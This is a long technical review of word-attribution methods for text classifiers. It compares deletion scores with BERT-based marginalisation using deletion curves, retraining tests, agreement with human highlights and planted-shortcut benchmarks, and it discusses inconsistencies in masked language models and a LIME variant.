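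For "hot", however, the objection is right. The likeliest alternative is "compressed", and "compressed air balloons" is hardly a phrase the classifier has learned to handle. Harbecke's draws for the comma in "good film, but very glum." include a similar case. BERT drew the comma 84 times, and the only other candidates drawn more than once were "art" and "quality", which produce texts like "good film art but very glum." Excluding the comma from the listed draws would raise its score from about 0.004 to about 0.09, entirely because of those two words.

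The repair also needs far more draws. With q = 0.9997, a word other than "hot" comes up about once in 3,300 draws, so 100 draws have only a 3 per cent chance of producing one. BERT returned the full stop in the same review all 100 times, which would leave no draws to average for the full stop's repaired score. Summing over the whole vocabulary avoids this problem, but dividing by 0.0003 magnifies any error in BERT's smallest probabilities more than 3,000 times.

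Harbecke and Alt's OLM-S, the standard deviation of the outputs over the replacements, partly solves this problem. If all the other words give the same output m, OLM-S equals the size of the gap times √(q(1 − q)), which shrinks more slowly than 1 − q as q approaches 1. For a word with a predictability of 0.99 and a gap of 1, the marginalisation score is 0.01 but OLM-S is about 0.10. A user can therefore spot a predictable word that matters by its near-zero score and clearly larger OLM-S. This works only if the draws include at least one other word, so it wouldn't help with the full stop.

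### Information that the context already contains

Harbecke noticed that averaging gives highly predictable words low scores, but he doesn't regard this as a fault. He wants to measure the additional information a word gives the model, and he argues that a word adds almost none if the rest of the text already makes it nearly certain. Harbecke and Alt likewise interpret the score as the value of the information the word adds.

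On this reading, a low score for "hot" is correct. If a stain covered that word in a printed copy of the premise, anyone could fill it in from "air balloons", so removing the stain would hardly change what we expect the classifier to return. For the same reason, a full stop at the end of a sentence scores near zero, which most people would accept.

Harbecke's experiment with CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, shows where this reading is useful. He took 165 ungrammatical and 678 grammatical sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. Words in the ungrammatical sentences scored 0.275 on average, compared with 0.038 in the grammatical ones. In "The person confessed responsible.", BERT often replaced "confessed" with "was" or "is", which made the sentence acceptable to the classifier. "Confessed" is unexpected there and is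 also much of the reason the sentence is ungrammatical.

No word scores above 0.08 in "Soaring temperatures are predicted for this weekend." This sentence's label also depends on its words, but BERT's replacements mostly keep it grammatical, so the scores can't reflect that dependence. Harbecke adds that the comparison isn't conclusive, because words in the two kinds of sentence may not have similar properties.

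The defence is weaker as an account of what a word gives *the classifier*, because q measures how well BERT can infer the word, and the classifier may not be able to infer it. Suppose a simple classifier returns 0.999 if a review contains "stepping" and 0.001 if it doesn't. BERT can infer the word from the rest of the review, but this classifier doesn't use the rest. "Stepping" gets a probability difference of only 0.02, even though it alone determines the output. It still ranks first, because every other word scores zero. Predictability can spoil the ranking only if the classifier also uses a less predictable word.

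Harbecke concedes that replacing one word at a time can't properly assess the structure "good … but … glum" in "good film, but very glum." He says one could argue that two of these words already determine the sentiment of the third. When several words share information, each gets little credit for it, because the others still supply it when we mask that word.

The information reading therefore suits someone who wants to know what a word adds once the rest of the text is known. It doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the word, or what would happen if someone changed it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a sentiment classifier favours films with a certain actor. In one review, the actor's first name comes just before the surname, so BERT gives the surname a probability of 0.99. If the classifier returns 0.90 for the review and 0.40 with any other surname, the surname's score is 0.005,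 or 0.08 bits. An auditor who took this as a measure of reliance would clear the classifier, although changing the surname would turn a positive label into a negative one.

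## What the comparative tests found

Averaging over likely replacements gives predictable words low scores, but it may still work better in practice if classifiers seldom depend on such words, or if natural replacements help more than the low scores hurt. To find out, Kim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues compared the two kinds of score over whole datasets. Their classifiers date from 2020 to 2022, and most are BERT models trained further on one task, so the results may not carry over to larger and newer models. Nobody knows the true contribution of each word in a real review, so every test has to use a proxy for it.

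### A curve for each method

Kim and colleagues drew their deletion curves by replacing tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and plotting the probability of the original label after each step. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. They sampled each replacement from BERT's probabilities to keep off-distribution inputs out of the test as well as the scores. They stopped after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly intact texts.

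On 700 sentences from SST-2, the area was 0.4972 for marginalisation, 0.5170 for [UNK] and 0.5284 for [PAD]. From these differences of only two or three hundredths, Kim and colleagues conclude that averaging captures token importance more accurately. They give no margin of error and did not include plain deletion in the comparison.

Pham and colleagues repeated the test with deletion included. They also drew a second curve, for which they deleted the top-ranked tokens instead of replacing them. They ran both curves on SST-2 and e-SNLI with BERT, and on SST-2 again with RoBERTa supplying the replacements (lower is better):

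| Dataset and language model | How the curve removes tokens | Marginalisation | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | deletes them | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | **0.4241** |
| SST-2, BERT | replaces them | **0.4922** | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | deletes them | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | **0.2506** |
| e-SNLI, BERT | replaces them | **0.2816** | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
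| SST-2, RoBERTa | deletes them | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | **0.4416** |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | replaces them | **0.4798** | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

Marginalisation comes first whenever the curve replaces tokens and last whenever it deletes them. Deletion always comes first on the curve that deletes. (The area for deletion on that curve changes from 0.4241 to 0.4416 with RoBERTa, although neither the score nor the curve uses replacements, so something besides the source of the replacements must have changed too.)

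The first step of each curve shows why this happens. Deleting one token changes the classifier's output to f(x) minus that token's deletion score, so deleting the token with the highest score lowers the output the most. If we instead draw a replacement from BERT's probabilities, the expected output is the weighted average that marginalisation subtracts from f(x), so replacing the token with the highest marginalisation score gives the lowest expected output. Each method is therefore optimal for the first step of its own curve. This isn't guaranteed at later steps, because both methods compute their scores with all the other words in place, but a 20-token review has only four steps, so the guarantee covers a quarter of them. Pham and colleagues used BERT's most likely token instead of a random draw, so the argument holds only approximately for their curve.

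The review "good film, but very glum." shows the effect. Deletion ranks "good" first because removing it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to about zero. Replacing "good" with BERT's candidates only lowers the probability to 0.74 on average. The averaged score ranks "film" above "good" because replacing "film" lowers the probability to 0.41 on average, although deleting it leaves the probability high. Whichever of the two words is ranked higher, one of the curves will support that ranking.

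Replacing tokens also makes the test depend on how predictable each word is. When BERT puts the original word back, the text doesn't change and the curve doesn't fall. A ranking that puts a predictable word first therefore gets no drop from that step, even if the classifier relies heavily on the word. Marginalisation tends to rank such words low, so it does well on a test that doesn't measure their importance.

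Deletion's lead on its own curve is about three times marginalisation's lead on the other (0.049 against 0.014 on SST-2, and 0.141 against 0.051 on e-SNLI). These leads can't be combined to show that deletion is better overall, because the two curves don't share a scale. Replacing a word can leave the text unchanged or nearly so, which gives the methods less room to differ on marginalisation's curve.

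Marginalisation's lead over fixed symbols also shrank in the repeat. Kim and colleagues had found it 0.031 ahead of [PAD], while Pham and colleagues found a lead of 0.005, partly because they averaged over only the ten likeliest candidates. With the original threshold, the area was 0.4824 and the lead was 0.015. The difference between the two versions of marginalisation was therefore larger than the ten-candidate version's lead over [PAD].

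### Looking for a neutral way to remove words

Pham and colleagues point out that other common tests should have the same bias. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls when one removes the highest-scored tokens, and *sufficiency* how far it falls when one keeps only those. Both tests remove tokens, so they favour scores computed by removing tokens in the same way.

The problem isn't specific to text. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion curves for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, using one image classifier and varying only what they put in place of the removed pixels. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one filling to another. They also proved that this can happen with the simplest model there is, a linear one:

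f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In a linear model, setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever xᵢ is. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 3, and another has weight 2 and value 1. Zeroing the first changes the output by 3 and zeroing the second changes it by 2, so the first should rank higher. Noise of equal size changes the output twice as much through the second feature, so by this test the second should rank higher. The two tests give opposite rankings even though the model is fully known.

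Picard and colleagues wanted a way to fill in masked pixels that would remove their information without producing off-distribution images. None of the methods they tested did both. Using a generative model's guess, the image counterpart of using BERT, didn't solve the problem either. Text seems to involve a similar trade-off, because deleting a word may leave an odd sentence, while BERT usually leaves a normal sentence but may put the same word back.

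One response is to state which input changes a score is supposed to predict the effects of, instead of looking for a neutral test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a score as faithful for a chosen family of changes if it predicts their effects within some tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. A deletion score meets the first condition perfectly for single-word deletions, and a marginalisation score does so for single replacements drawn from BERT, so the reversal in the table is not a contradiction. The second condition is harder for both to meet, because ordinary training includes neither texts with words deleted nor texts with words replaced by BERT.

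Hase and colleagues found that this second condition affects test results considerably. They compared explanation methods on ordinary BERT classifiers and on classifiers trained with Counterfactual Training, which includes texts with tokens removed. One of their methods, random search, tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set that scores best on the test itself. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 points for the ordinary classifiers to 31.6 for the others. LIME's fell from 52.0 to 36.3, so random search scored higher than LIME on the ordinary classifiers and lower on the others, although their margins of error overlap in both cases. Across five datasets and both kinds of training, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine comparisons out of ten. Optimising a test directly evidently helps a method score well on it, and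 each deletion curve has one method that directly optimises its first step.

Researchers still use these tests, with some refinements. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Instead of removing whole tokens, these blank out a random part of each token's vector in proportion to its score, which is meant to keep the altered input closer to real inputs. *Noiser* prefers the soft versions because removing whole tokens treats all the selected tokens alike, however much their scores differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for every method and adds a random baseline. These refinements make comparisons fairer in other respects, but each test still uses only one way of removing tokens.

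### Retraining without the important words

Hooker and colleagues designed the retraining test, ROAR (remove and retrain), to avoid off-distribution inputs. It removes the highest-scored words from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on the remaining text and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier has learned from texts with words missing, such texts are familiar to it. The lower its accuracy, the more useful the removed words must have been.

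Pham and colleagues applied the test to SST-2 with 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the tokens removed. They did this once by deleting the tokens and once by replacing them with BERT. For each condition they trained five classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 92.62 per cent on intact data. The table gives the averages after removal:

| Accuracy (%) | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
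|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion scores | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 | 76.79 | 71.95 | 67.62 |
| Marginalisation scores | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 | 77.36 | 71.56 | 67.68 |
| Random choice | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 | 89.38 | 88.23 | 85.21 |
| p-value, deletion against marginalisation | 0.037 | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.267 | 0.631 | 0.925 |

Both methods find useful words. Deleting the top tenth of tokens ranked by either method lowers performance by 16 to 18 points, compared with about 3 for a random tenth. The two methods hardly differ. Deletion does slightly better in four of the six conditions and marginalisation in two, and only the difference at 10 per cent deleted is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

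Even that result is fragile. If the two methods were equally good and the six comparisons independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.0083. The five classifiers per condition also differ only in their retraining, and the scores all came from a single original classifier, so we can't infer from the p-value whether deletion would do better again with a different original classifier.

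The lack of other significant differences isn't strong evidence that the methods are equal either. Accuracy typically varied by about a point between the five classifiers, so a difference would have to be roughly 1.5 points to reach significance. The test does support Pham and colleagues' more careful statement that they found no evidence that averaging is better.

Retraining also tests a different classifier from the one the scores describe. Suppose the original classifier ignores a word that would have helped it. The correct score for that word is zero, but removing it could still lower the accuracy of a new classifier that learns to use it. Conversely, if the original classifier relies on "great" and the review also contains "wonderful", removing "great" may not lower the new classifier's accuracy. Hase and colleagues add that the test can only judge large sets of explanations, not individual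 ones.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that in image tests the shape of the removed region reveals information about the label, and that this strongly affects the results. Closing the gap after a deleted word leaves no shape, but the deletion could still reveal the label. Suppose we remove the words that most support each review's label. "Great" disappears from the positive reviews and stays in negative ones such as "not a great film", so the new classifier could learn that "great" means a negative review. Its accuracy would then be higher than the remaining evidence justifies. Pham and colleagues didn't test for this, and it could affect the two methods differently.

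### Agreement with human highlights

Pham and colleagues compared both kinds of score with people's judgments of which words support the label, using three datasets that include such judgments. For SST, they used phrases that people had rated clearly positive or negative. For e-SNLI, they first used words that at least two of three annotators had highlighted, then only words that all three had highlighted. The MultiRC annotators had marked whole sentences, so every token in a marked sentence counted as important.

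Pham and colleagues turned the scores into highlights by setting negative scores to zero and marking every token that scored above a threshold, using the threshold that worked best for each method. *Precision* is the share of a method's highlights that people had also marked, *recall* is the share of people's marks that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

| | SST | e-SNLI, at least two annotators | e-SNLI, all three | MultiRC |
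|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, marginalisation | 0.513 | 0.460 | 0.381 | 0.178 |
| Precision, deletion | 0.476 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.194 |
| Recall, marginalisation | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.570 | 0.063 |
| Recall, deletion | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.288 |
| F1, marginalisation | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.457 | 0.093 |
| F1, deletion | 0.534 | 0.544 | 0.521 | 0.232 |
| Tokens marked by marginalisation (%) | 30 | 21 | 14 | 6 |
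| Tokens marked by deletion (%) | 40 | 19 | 10 | 27 |
| Tokens marked by people (%) | 37 | 18 | 9 | 16 |

Deletion has the higher F1 everywhere. Marginalisation has the higher precision on SST, where it marks fewer tokens. The most striking difference is on MultiRC, where deletion finds 4.6 times as many of the marked tokens and has 2.5 times the F1. (Pham and colleagues' text gives factors of two for recall and four for F1, which doesn't match their own table.)

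The last three rows show that neither method agrees with the annotators on MultiRC much beyond chance, and that nearly all of the gap in recall comes from deletion marking more tokens. If a method marked tokens at random, its precision would equal the share of tokens that the annotators marked, and its recall would equal the share that it marked itself. Random marking would therefore have a precision of about 0.16, and the two methods reach 0.178 and 0.194. Deletion marks 27 per cent of the tokens and has a recall of 0.288, compared with 0.27 for random marking at the same rate. Marginalisation marks 6 per cent and has a recall of 0.063, compared with 0.06.

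Marginalisation marks so few tokens because of the thresholds chosen. Pham and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 upwards, but the average absolute score on MultiRC was 0.02 for marginalisation and 0.09 for deletion. Most tokens' marginalisation scores therefore fell below the lowest threshold. Marking the same number of tokens for each method would have removed this effect.

F1 is a poor guide on SST as well. Marking every token would give a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.54, which is slightly better than either method. On MultiRC, the same approach would give an F1 of 0.28, also better than both. The e-SNLI results are more informative because both methods have two to five times the precision of random marking. On that dataset, deletion leads by 0.02 on words that at least two annotators highlighted and by 0.06 on words that all three highlighted. Pham and colleagues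 report no margins of error for these figures.

### Agreement with the sentiment of single words

Kim and colleagues had used a related standard and got the opposite result. Using SST-2's sentiment tags, they measured what share of the positively tagged words in a positive review were among its ten highest-scored tokens. Over 100 sentences, the average share was 0.72 for marginalisation and 0.64 for [PAD]. Both methods pick ten tokens, so neither gains by marking more. But ten tokens is about half of an average review, and a random half would contain about half of the positive words. Any method gets a perfect score on a review of ten tokens or fewer. Kim and colleagues also left plain deletion out of this test, so it doesn't contradict Pham and colleagues' findings.

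The averages for neutral words mentioned earlier, 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with [PAD], depend on the same tags. Low scores for neutral words are a merit only if the method gives other words higher scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by three would lower its average for neutral words without explaining anything more. Marginalisation scores do tend to be smaller overall. On SST, Pham and colleagues found an average of 0.17 for marginalisation and 0.22 for deletion, which is 1.3 times as large. For neutral words, the [PAD] average is 3.3 times the marginalisation average. If [PAD] scores are similar in overall size to deletion scores, a uniform reduction explains only a small part of that difference.

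However, the reduction is largest for predictable words. Neutral words are probably easier to predict than sentiment words, so their scores are likely to fall more, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

Positive and negative scores may also cancel out. Let μ be the average output over the replacements at one position. If the writer's own word were a draw from BERT's probabilities, its expected score, measured as a probability difference, would be

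Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · [f(x₋ᵢ, w) − μ] = μ − μ = 0

Unlike replacement with [PAD], the formula thus pulls the average score of ordinary words towards zero even for a classifier that depends on them. The cancellation isn't exact with log-odds. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged absolute values, in which case it wouldn't occur. Dividing the average for neutral words by the average for sentiment words under each method would give a better comparison, but they report only the averages for neutral words.

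### What people mark and what the classifier uses

Highlights and sentiment tags record what people think. Sarpong and Commey describe faithfulness as whether a score reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. If a classifier relies on an actor's name that people did not highlight, a faithful method scores lower when compared with their highlights.

Pham and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that classifiers which predict human labels well should rely on the words that people consider important. This is more plausible for e-SNLI, where their classifier is right 91 per cent of the time, than for MultiRC, where it is right 69 per cent of the time. Even an accurate classifier can reach the right label from the wrong words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite a study by Heyen and colleagues, who used LIME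 on four sizes of one language model and found that explanations became more faithful as the model grew but no closer to human judgement. In that study, comprehensiveness gave different results from the other measures of faithfulness, which is another reason not to rely on a single removal-based test.

### Rules planted in the data

A more direct approach is to make sure in advance which words decide the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting simple rules in three datasets, one of them SST-2:

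1. They invented tokens that didn't occur in the data and inserted them into copies of real texts. In the simplest case, one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1. The harder rules need two tokens together, or two in a particular order.
2. They trained one classifier on the original data and another on a mixture that included the altered texts.
3. They tested both on texts that all contained a planted rule. The classifier trained on the mixture was right at least 99.7 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time, so the planted tokens must be what decides the label.
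4. They checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

The results varied widely with the classifier. Ranking tokens by the size of the gradient (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector) found 87 to 100 per cent of the planted tokens in BERT, but only about half of them in most tests on an LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector found every single-token rule in the LSTM, but only 29 to 59 per cent of them in BERT. Pham and colleagues compared marginalisation and deletion only on BERT classifiers, and given this variation, their results may not hold for other designs. Bastings and colleagues ran each of their experiments only once.

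The comparative tests included neither marginalisation nor single-word deletion. In the closest result, LIME did worse on average when it deleted words than when it replaced them with [UNK] or [MASK]. LIME removes many words at a time, so this may not apply to removing just one. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which tests a new method of finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also uses LIME and a gradient method for comparison.

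Kamp and colleagues gave BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no token or position could be informative. One dataset contained only commas and full stops. An unbiased method should pick its top token equally often from every position, but all six methods they tried showed consistent preferences, such as for the start of the text. The same design could be used to test whether marginalisation or deletion favours commas for reasons unrelated to the label, a question raised by Kim and colleagues' comma example.

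Bastings and colleagues' test would need some care to run on the two methods, because a planted token that means "positive" may appear in a review that is already positive. Removing the token then leaves the output high, so both methods give this decisive token a score near zero. Bastings and colleagues also built a version that avoids this problem by making the planted rule always contradict the original label.

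Their invented tokens would also hide marginalisation's main weakness, which is that it lowers the scores of predictable words. These tokens weren't in BERT's training data, so it can't predict them. But Bastings and colleagues note that one could use an existing word instead, as long as no text in the data contradicts the rule. "Stepping" before "stone" would be suitable, because BERT predicts it almost with certainty. The test would then show how often a less predictable word outranks "stepping", and whether deletion finds it more reliably than marginalisation does.

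## Replacing several words at once

Deletion and averaging over replacements both change one word at a time, which gives misleading scores when a classifier responds to a combination of words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier returns 0.9 for "positive" if the review "a great, wonderful film" keeps "great", "wonderful" or both, and 0.5 if it keeps neither. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 0.9, so each word scores zero, even though deleting both lowers the output by 0.4.

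Scoring words one at a time can also overstate a phrase's effect. If the classifier responds to "top notch" only as a complete phrase, deleting either word lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. Each word then scores 0.4, and the sum is twice the effect of deleting the whole phrase.

Averaging makes the problem with repetition worse, because with "wonderful" still in the sentence, BERT would mostly replace "great" with other words of praise.

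### Filling two gaps

The obvious remedy is to score the two words as a unit. Kim and colleagues give a formula for this, in which x₋ᵢⱼ is the text with gaps at positions i and j:

p(c | x₋ᵢⱼ) = Σ Σ p(c | wᵢ, wⱼ, x₋ᵢⱼ) · p(wᵢ | wⱼ, x₋ᵢⱼ) · p(wⱼ | x₋ᵢⱼ)

The sums run over all candidates for both positions. In practice:

1. Mask both positions and run BERT, which gives the probabilities of the candidates for position j.
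2. Put one candidate into position j, leave position i masked and run BERT again. This gives the probabilities for position i next to that candidate.
3. Complete the text with each candidate for position i, run the target model and multiply its output by both probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate at position j and add everything up.

The pair's score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average. The two tokens don't have to be neighbours, and Kim and colleagues note that the same procedure works for more than two.

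Replacing several words at once requires far more runs of the target model. The method's usual probability threshold of 0.00001 keeps an average of 791 candidates per token, so one pair of tokens takes about 791 × 791, or 626,000, runs. A 20-token review has 190 pairs, which would take about 119 million runs. Applying the threshold to the product of the two probabilities instead would leave fewer than 100,000 combinations per pair, because all the products add up to one, but that is still a lot of computation for one pair.

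Random draws scale much better. Harbecke and Alt mention phrases as possible units for OLM, although their experiments score words. To score a phrase, one would draw a word for one gap, then fill each remaining gap given the words already drawn. A hundred such draws take at most 100 runs of the target model, however long the phrase is, and the standard error stays at or below about 0.05, as for single words. BERT needs more runs than for a single word, because its predictions for later gaps depend on the earlier draws.

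Scoring words together also weakens the main objection to averaging, that predictable words score close to zero. Each word of "stepping stone" makes the other easy to predict, so neither can score more than about 0.02 as a difference in probability. With both words masked, the text reads "a good [MASK] [MASK] for director Sprecher", and many phrases fit. If BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.05 there (an invented figure) and then gave "stone" its usual 0.976, the pair's probability would be 0.05 × 0.976, or about 0.05, and the limit on its score would rise to about 0.95. The pair might still score low, but that would be because the classifier rated replacements such as "a good first film for director Sprecher" just as highly.

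### Which gap to fill first

Kim and colleagues fill position j before position i. For a single joint distribution over the two words, the order couldn't matter, because both of these products equal the probability of the pair:

p(wⱼ | x₋ᵢⱼ) · p(wᵢ | wⱼ, x₋ᵢⱼ) = p(wᵢ | x₋ᵢⱼ) · p(wⱼ | wᵢ, x₋ᵢⱼ)

A masked language model makes each prediction separately, and nothing in its training forces the two sides to agree. Suppose that with both words of "great fun" masked, BERT gives "great" 0.6 and "fun" 0.4. With "great" restored it gives "fun" 0.8, and with "fun" restored it gives "great" 0.9. Starting with "great", the probability of the pair is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but starting with "fun" it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the classifier returns 1 for "great fun" and 0 for everything else, the pair scores 0.52 in one order and 0.64 in the other. (These numbers are invented too.)

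Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting. With two positions and a vocabulary of two words, there are four possible texts. Their probabilities add up to one, so three numbers fix the whole joint distribution. A masked language model, however, makes a prediction for each position given each word in the other, which is four free numbers. With L positions and V words, the counts are:

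- joint distribution: V^L − 1
- predictions with one word masked: L · (V^L − V^(L−1))

With BERT's vocabulary, a joint distribution over two positions has about 932 million free numbers, while BERT's predictions of each word from the other have about 1.86 billion. The predictions may therefore not fit any single joint distribution. A left-to-right model has exactly as many free numbers as the joint distribution, so its predictions always fit one, but it can't use the text after a gap to fill it.

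Young and colleagues tested whether a trained model, RoBERTa, makes contradictory predictions. They took pairs of neighbouring words with two alternatives for each, such as "brown" or "white" and "cats" or "dogs". Eight predictions link the four combinations, and in a consistent model any seven of them determine the eighth. Over 7,431 such sets, RoBERTa's eighth probability differed from the one calculated from the other seven by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.3. This gap is larger than the error in a typical prediction because it combines the errors of all eight. If those errors were independent and of similar size, each prediction would be off by about a third.

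Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, tested whether the order of filling in words changes their joint probability. For tens of thousands of neighbouring word pairs, they computed the difference between the pair's log probabilities in the two orders. The differences were not centred on zero in any of the seven masked language models they tried, either on Wikipedia text or on news articles published after the models' training. With so many pairs, even a tiny bias would be statistically significant, and the median differences were close to zero. The wide spread around the median matters more for attribution, because a user who scores one phrase gets that phrase's discrepancy, not the average over thousands. The larger models tended to be more consistent between the two orders.

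Wagner and colleagues also found that when two words are masked, starting with the gap where the prediction is more certain usually gives the original words a higher probability. Choosing the order this way would tend to make phrases look less important, because a higher probability for the original words lowers the limit on their score.

Researchers disagree about whether masked training produces an implicit distribution over whole texts. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) argues that it does, and samples from that distribution. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) tested a common way to build such a distribution for two words, which multiplies BERT's predictions with one word masked and rescales the products. In five of eight comparisons, this method predicted the real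 pair worse than filling the two gaps independently did. Another construction, which would reproduce BERT's predictions exactly if they were compatible with each other, gave a result that also suggested they aren't.

Filling the gaps independently for attribution takes only one run of BERT, but it works badly for phrases. Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured this using *perplexity*, where a value of 20 means that the correct word gets a probability of one in 20 on (geometric) average. On SNLI sentences, BERT base had a perplexity of 19.0 for two randomly chosen words and 74.7 for two neighbouring ones. Fitting a joint distribution as closely as possible to BERT's predictions lowered the perplexity for neighbouring words to 21.6, but each pair took more than 28,000 runs of BERT, which is impractical for a whole dataset.

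None of these experiments computed attribution scores, so we don't know how much the order in which the gaps are filled typically changes a phrase's score. The effect could be small if the classifier treats most of the likely replacements alike. Anyone using the joint formula can check by filling the gaps in both orders and comparing the scores.

### Less context, weaker guesses

Masking more words also makes BERT's predictions vaguer and less dependent on what the text was about, because each masked word removes evidence for predicting the others. Harbecke and Alt warn that the language model's error could increase as more of the input is hidden, and Kim and colleagues stopped their deletion curve at 20 per cent for this reason.

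*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows roughly how fast this happens. The researchers trained a separate model for each share of masked tokens and found a perplexity of 17.7 at 15 per cent, 69.4 at 40 per cent and 1,141 at 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the correct token therefore gets a probability of less than one in a thousand, as a geometric average. The original BERT would probably do worse than these models at the higher rates, because it trained only at 15 per cent.

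Neighbouring masked tokens are also rare in BERT's training. If 15 per cent of tokens are picked at random, both tokens in a neighbouring pair are picked only about 2 per cent of the time. Wettig and colleagues use "[MASK] Kong" to show how easy it can be to predict a masked word when its neighbour is visible. With both words masked, BERT has to predict "Hong Kong" from the rest of the text.

### LIME with BERT in the gaps

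LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), takes a different approach to combinations. It removes many random sets of words and estimates each word's contribution from all the results together. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps for a text with d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with equal chances, then delete s randomly chosen words.
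2. Run the target model on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times (5,000 by default) and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score.

The fit gives more weight to texts missing fewer words. At the default setting, a text missing half its words counts about half as much as an intact one, and a text missing 90 per cent counts about 2 per cent as much. This setting is fairly arbitrary. In an example by Mardaoui and Garreau, changing it turned the score of the word "came" from negative to positive.

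LIME does give credit to words that repeat each other. In "a great, wonderful film", "great" changes the output in the random texts that lack "wonderful". If each word is missing half the time independently of the other, and all texts count equally, the output averages 0.9 with "great" and 0.7 without it. Each word therefore scores 0.2, and the two scores add up to the full 0.4. But "top" and "notch" also score 0.2 each, so the scores don't show whether either word alone would have been enough or both were necessary.

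Deleting several words at once produces many badly damaged texts. Pham and colleagues found that LIME's deletions, which remove about half the words on average, lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16.38 points on SST, 25.74 on e-SNLI and 17.85 on MultiRC. Deleting a single word lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, so realistic replacements have more room to help when many words are removed.

How much more is unclear because, as with single words, some of the loss comes from missing information rather than broken grammar. Measuring accuracy on the same texts with the gaps filled by BERT would help separate these two causes, but Pham and colleagues' table doesn't include that.

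Their variant of LIME makes the same kind of random gaps but fills each one with BERT's most likely word. They don't average over several candidates, partly because that would take too long and partly because, they say, the top word already has a probability of at least 0.81. That figure comes only from texts with one masked word, which BERT guessed correctly. With half the words masked, the top guess must usually be much less certain, so the variant tests one of many possible texts. Filling all the gaps at once or one at a time gave similar results, which suggests that the filling method matters less for scores that combine 1,000 random texts than it might for a single phrase.

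The retraining test on SST-2, in which a lower accuracy is better, favours the variant:

| Accuracy after removal (%) | LIME with deletion | LIME with BERT | LIME with fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.15 |
| 20% deleted | 75.30 | 72.22 | 70.85 |
| 30% deleted | 77.45 | 70.82 | 70.48 |
| 10% replaced by BERT | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.19 |
| 20% replaced by BERT | 73.44 | 70.44 | 69.77 |
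| 30% replaced by BERT | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.61 |
| 10% replaced by fine-tuned BERT | 78.83 | 75.78 | 76.08 |
| 20% replaced by fine-tuned BERT | 74.47 | 71.33 | 70.92 |
| 30% replaced by fine-tuned BERT | 72.18 | 68.76 | 71.08 |

LIME with BERT beats ordinary LIME in all nine rows. In eight of them, the gap is more than three times its standard error, if the margins that Pham and colleagues report are standard deviations. The variant also does better when the test deletes tokens, so its success doesn't come only from using BERT for both the scores and the test. These results are much stronger evidence than any from the same test for single words.

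The largest gap, 6.6 points, needs some caution. Ordinary LIME's accuracy rises from 75.30 to 77.45 per cent as the share of deleted tokens goes from 20 to 30 per cent, although the new classifiers have less text to learn from. The pattern of deletions may reveal the label, as discussed earlier. LIME's scores also depend on random draws. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes documented instability across repeated runs, which retraining five classifiers on one set of scores doesn't measure.

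Even if LIME with BERT is better than LIME, it isn't consistently better than plain deletion. Pham and colleagues also tested single-word deletion under the conditions in six of the rows. LIME with BERT has the lower accuracy in three of them, and single-word deletion has the lower accuracy in the other three. For a 20-token review, single-word deletion takes 21 runs of the classifier, whereas Pham and colleagues' LIME with BERT takes 1,000, plus the runs of BERT.

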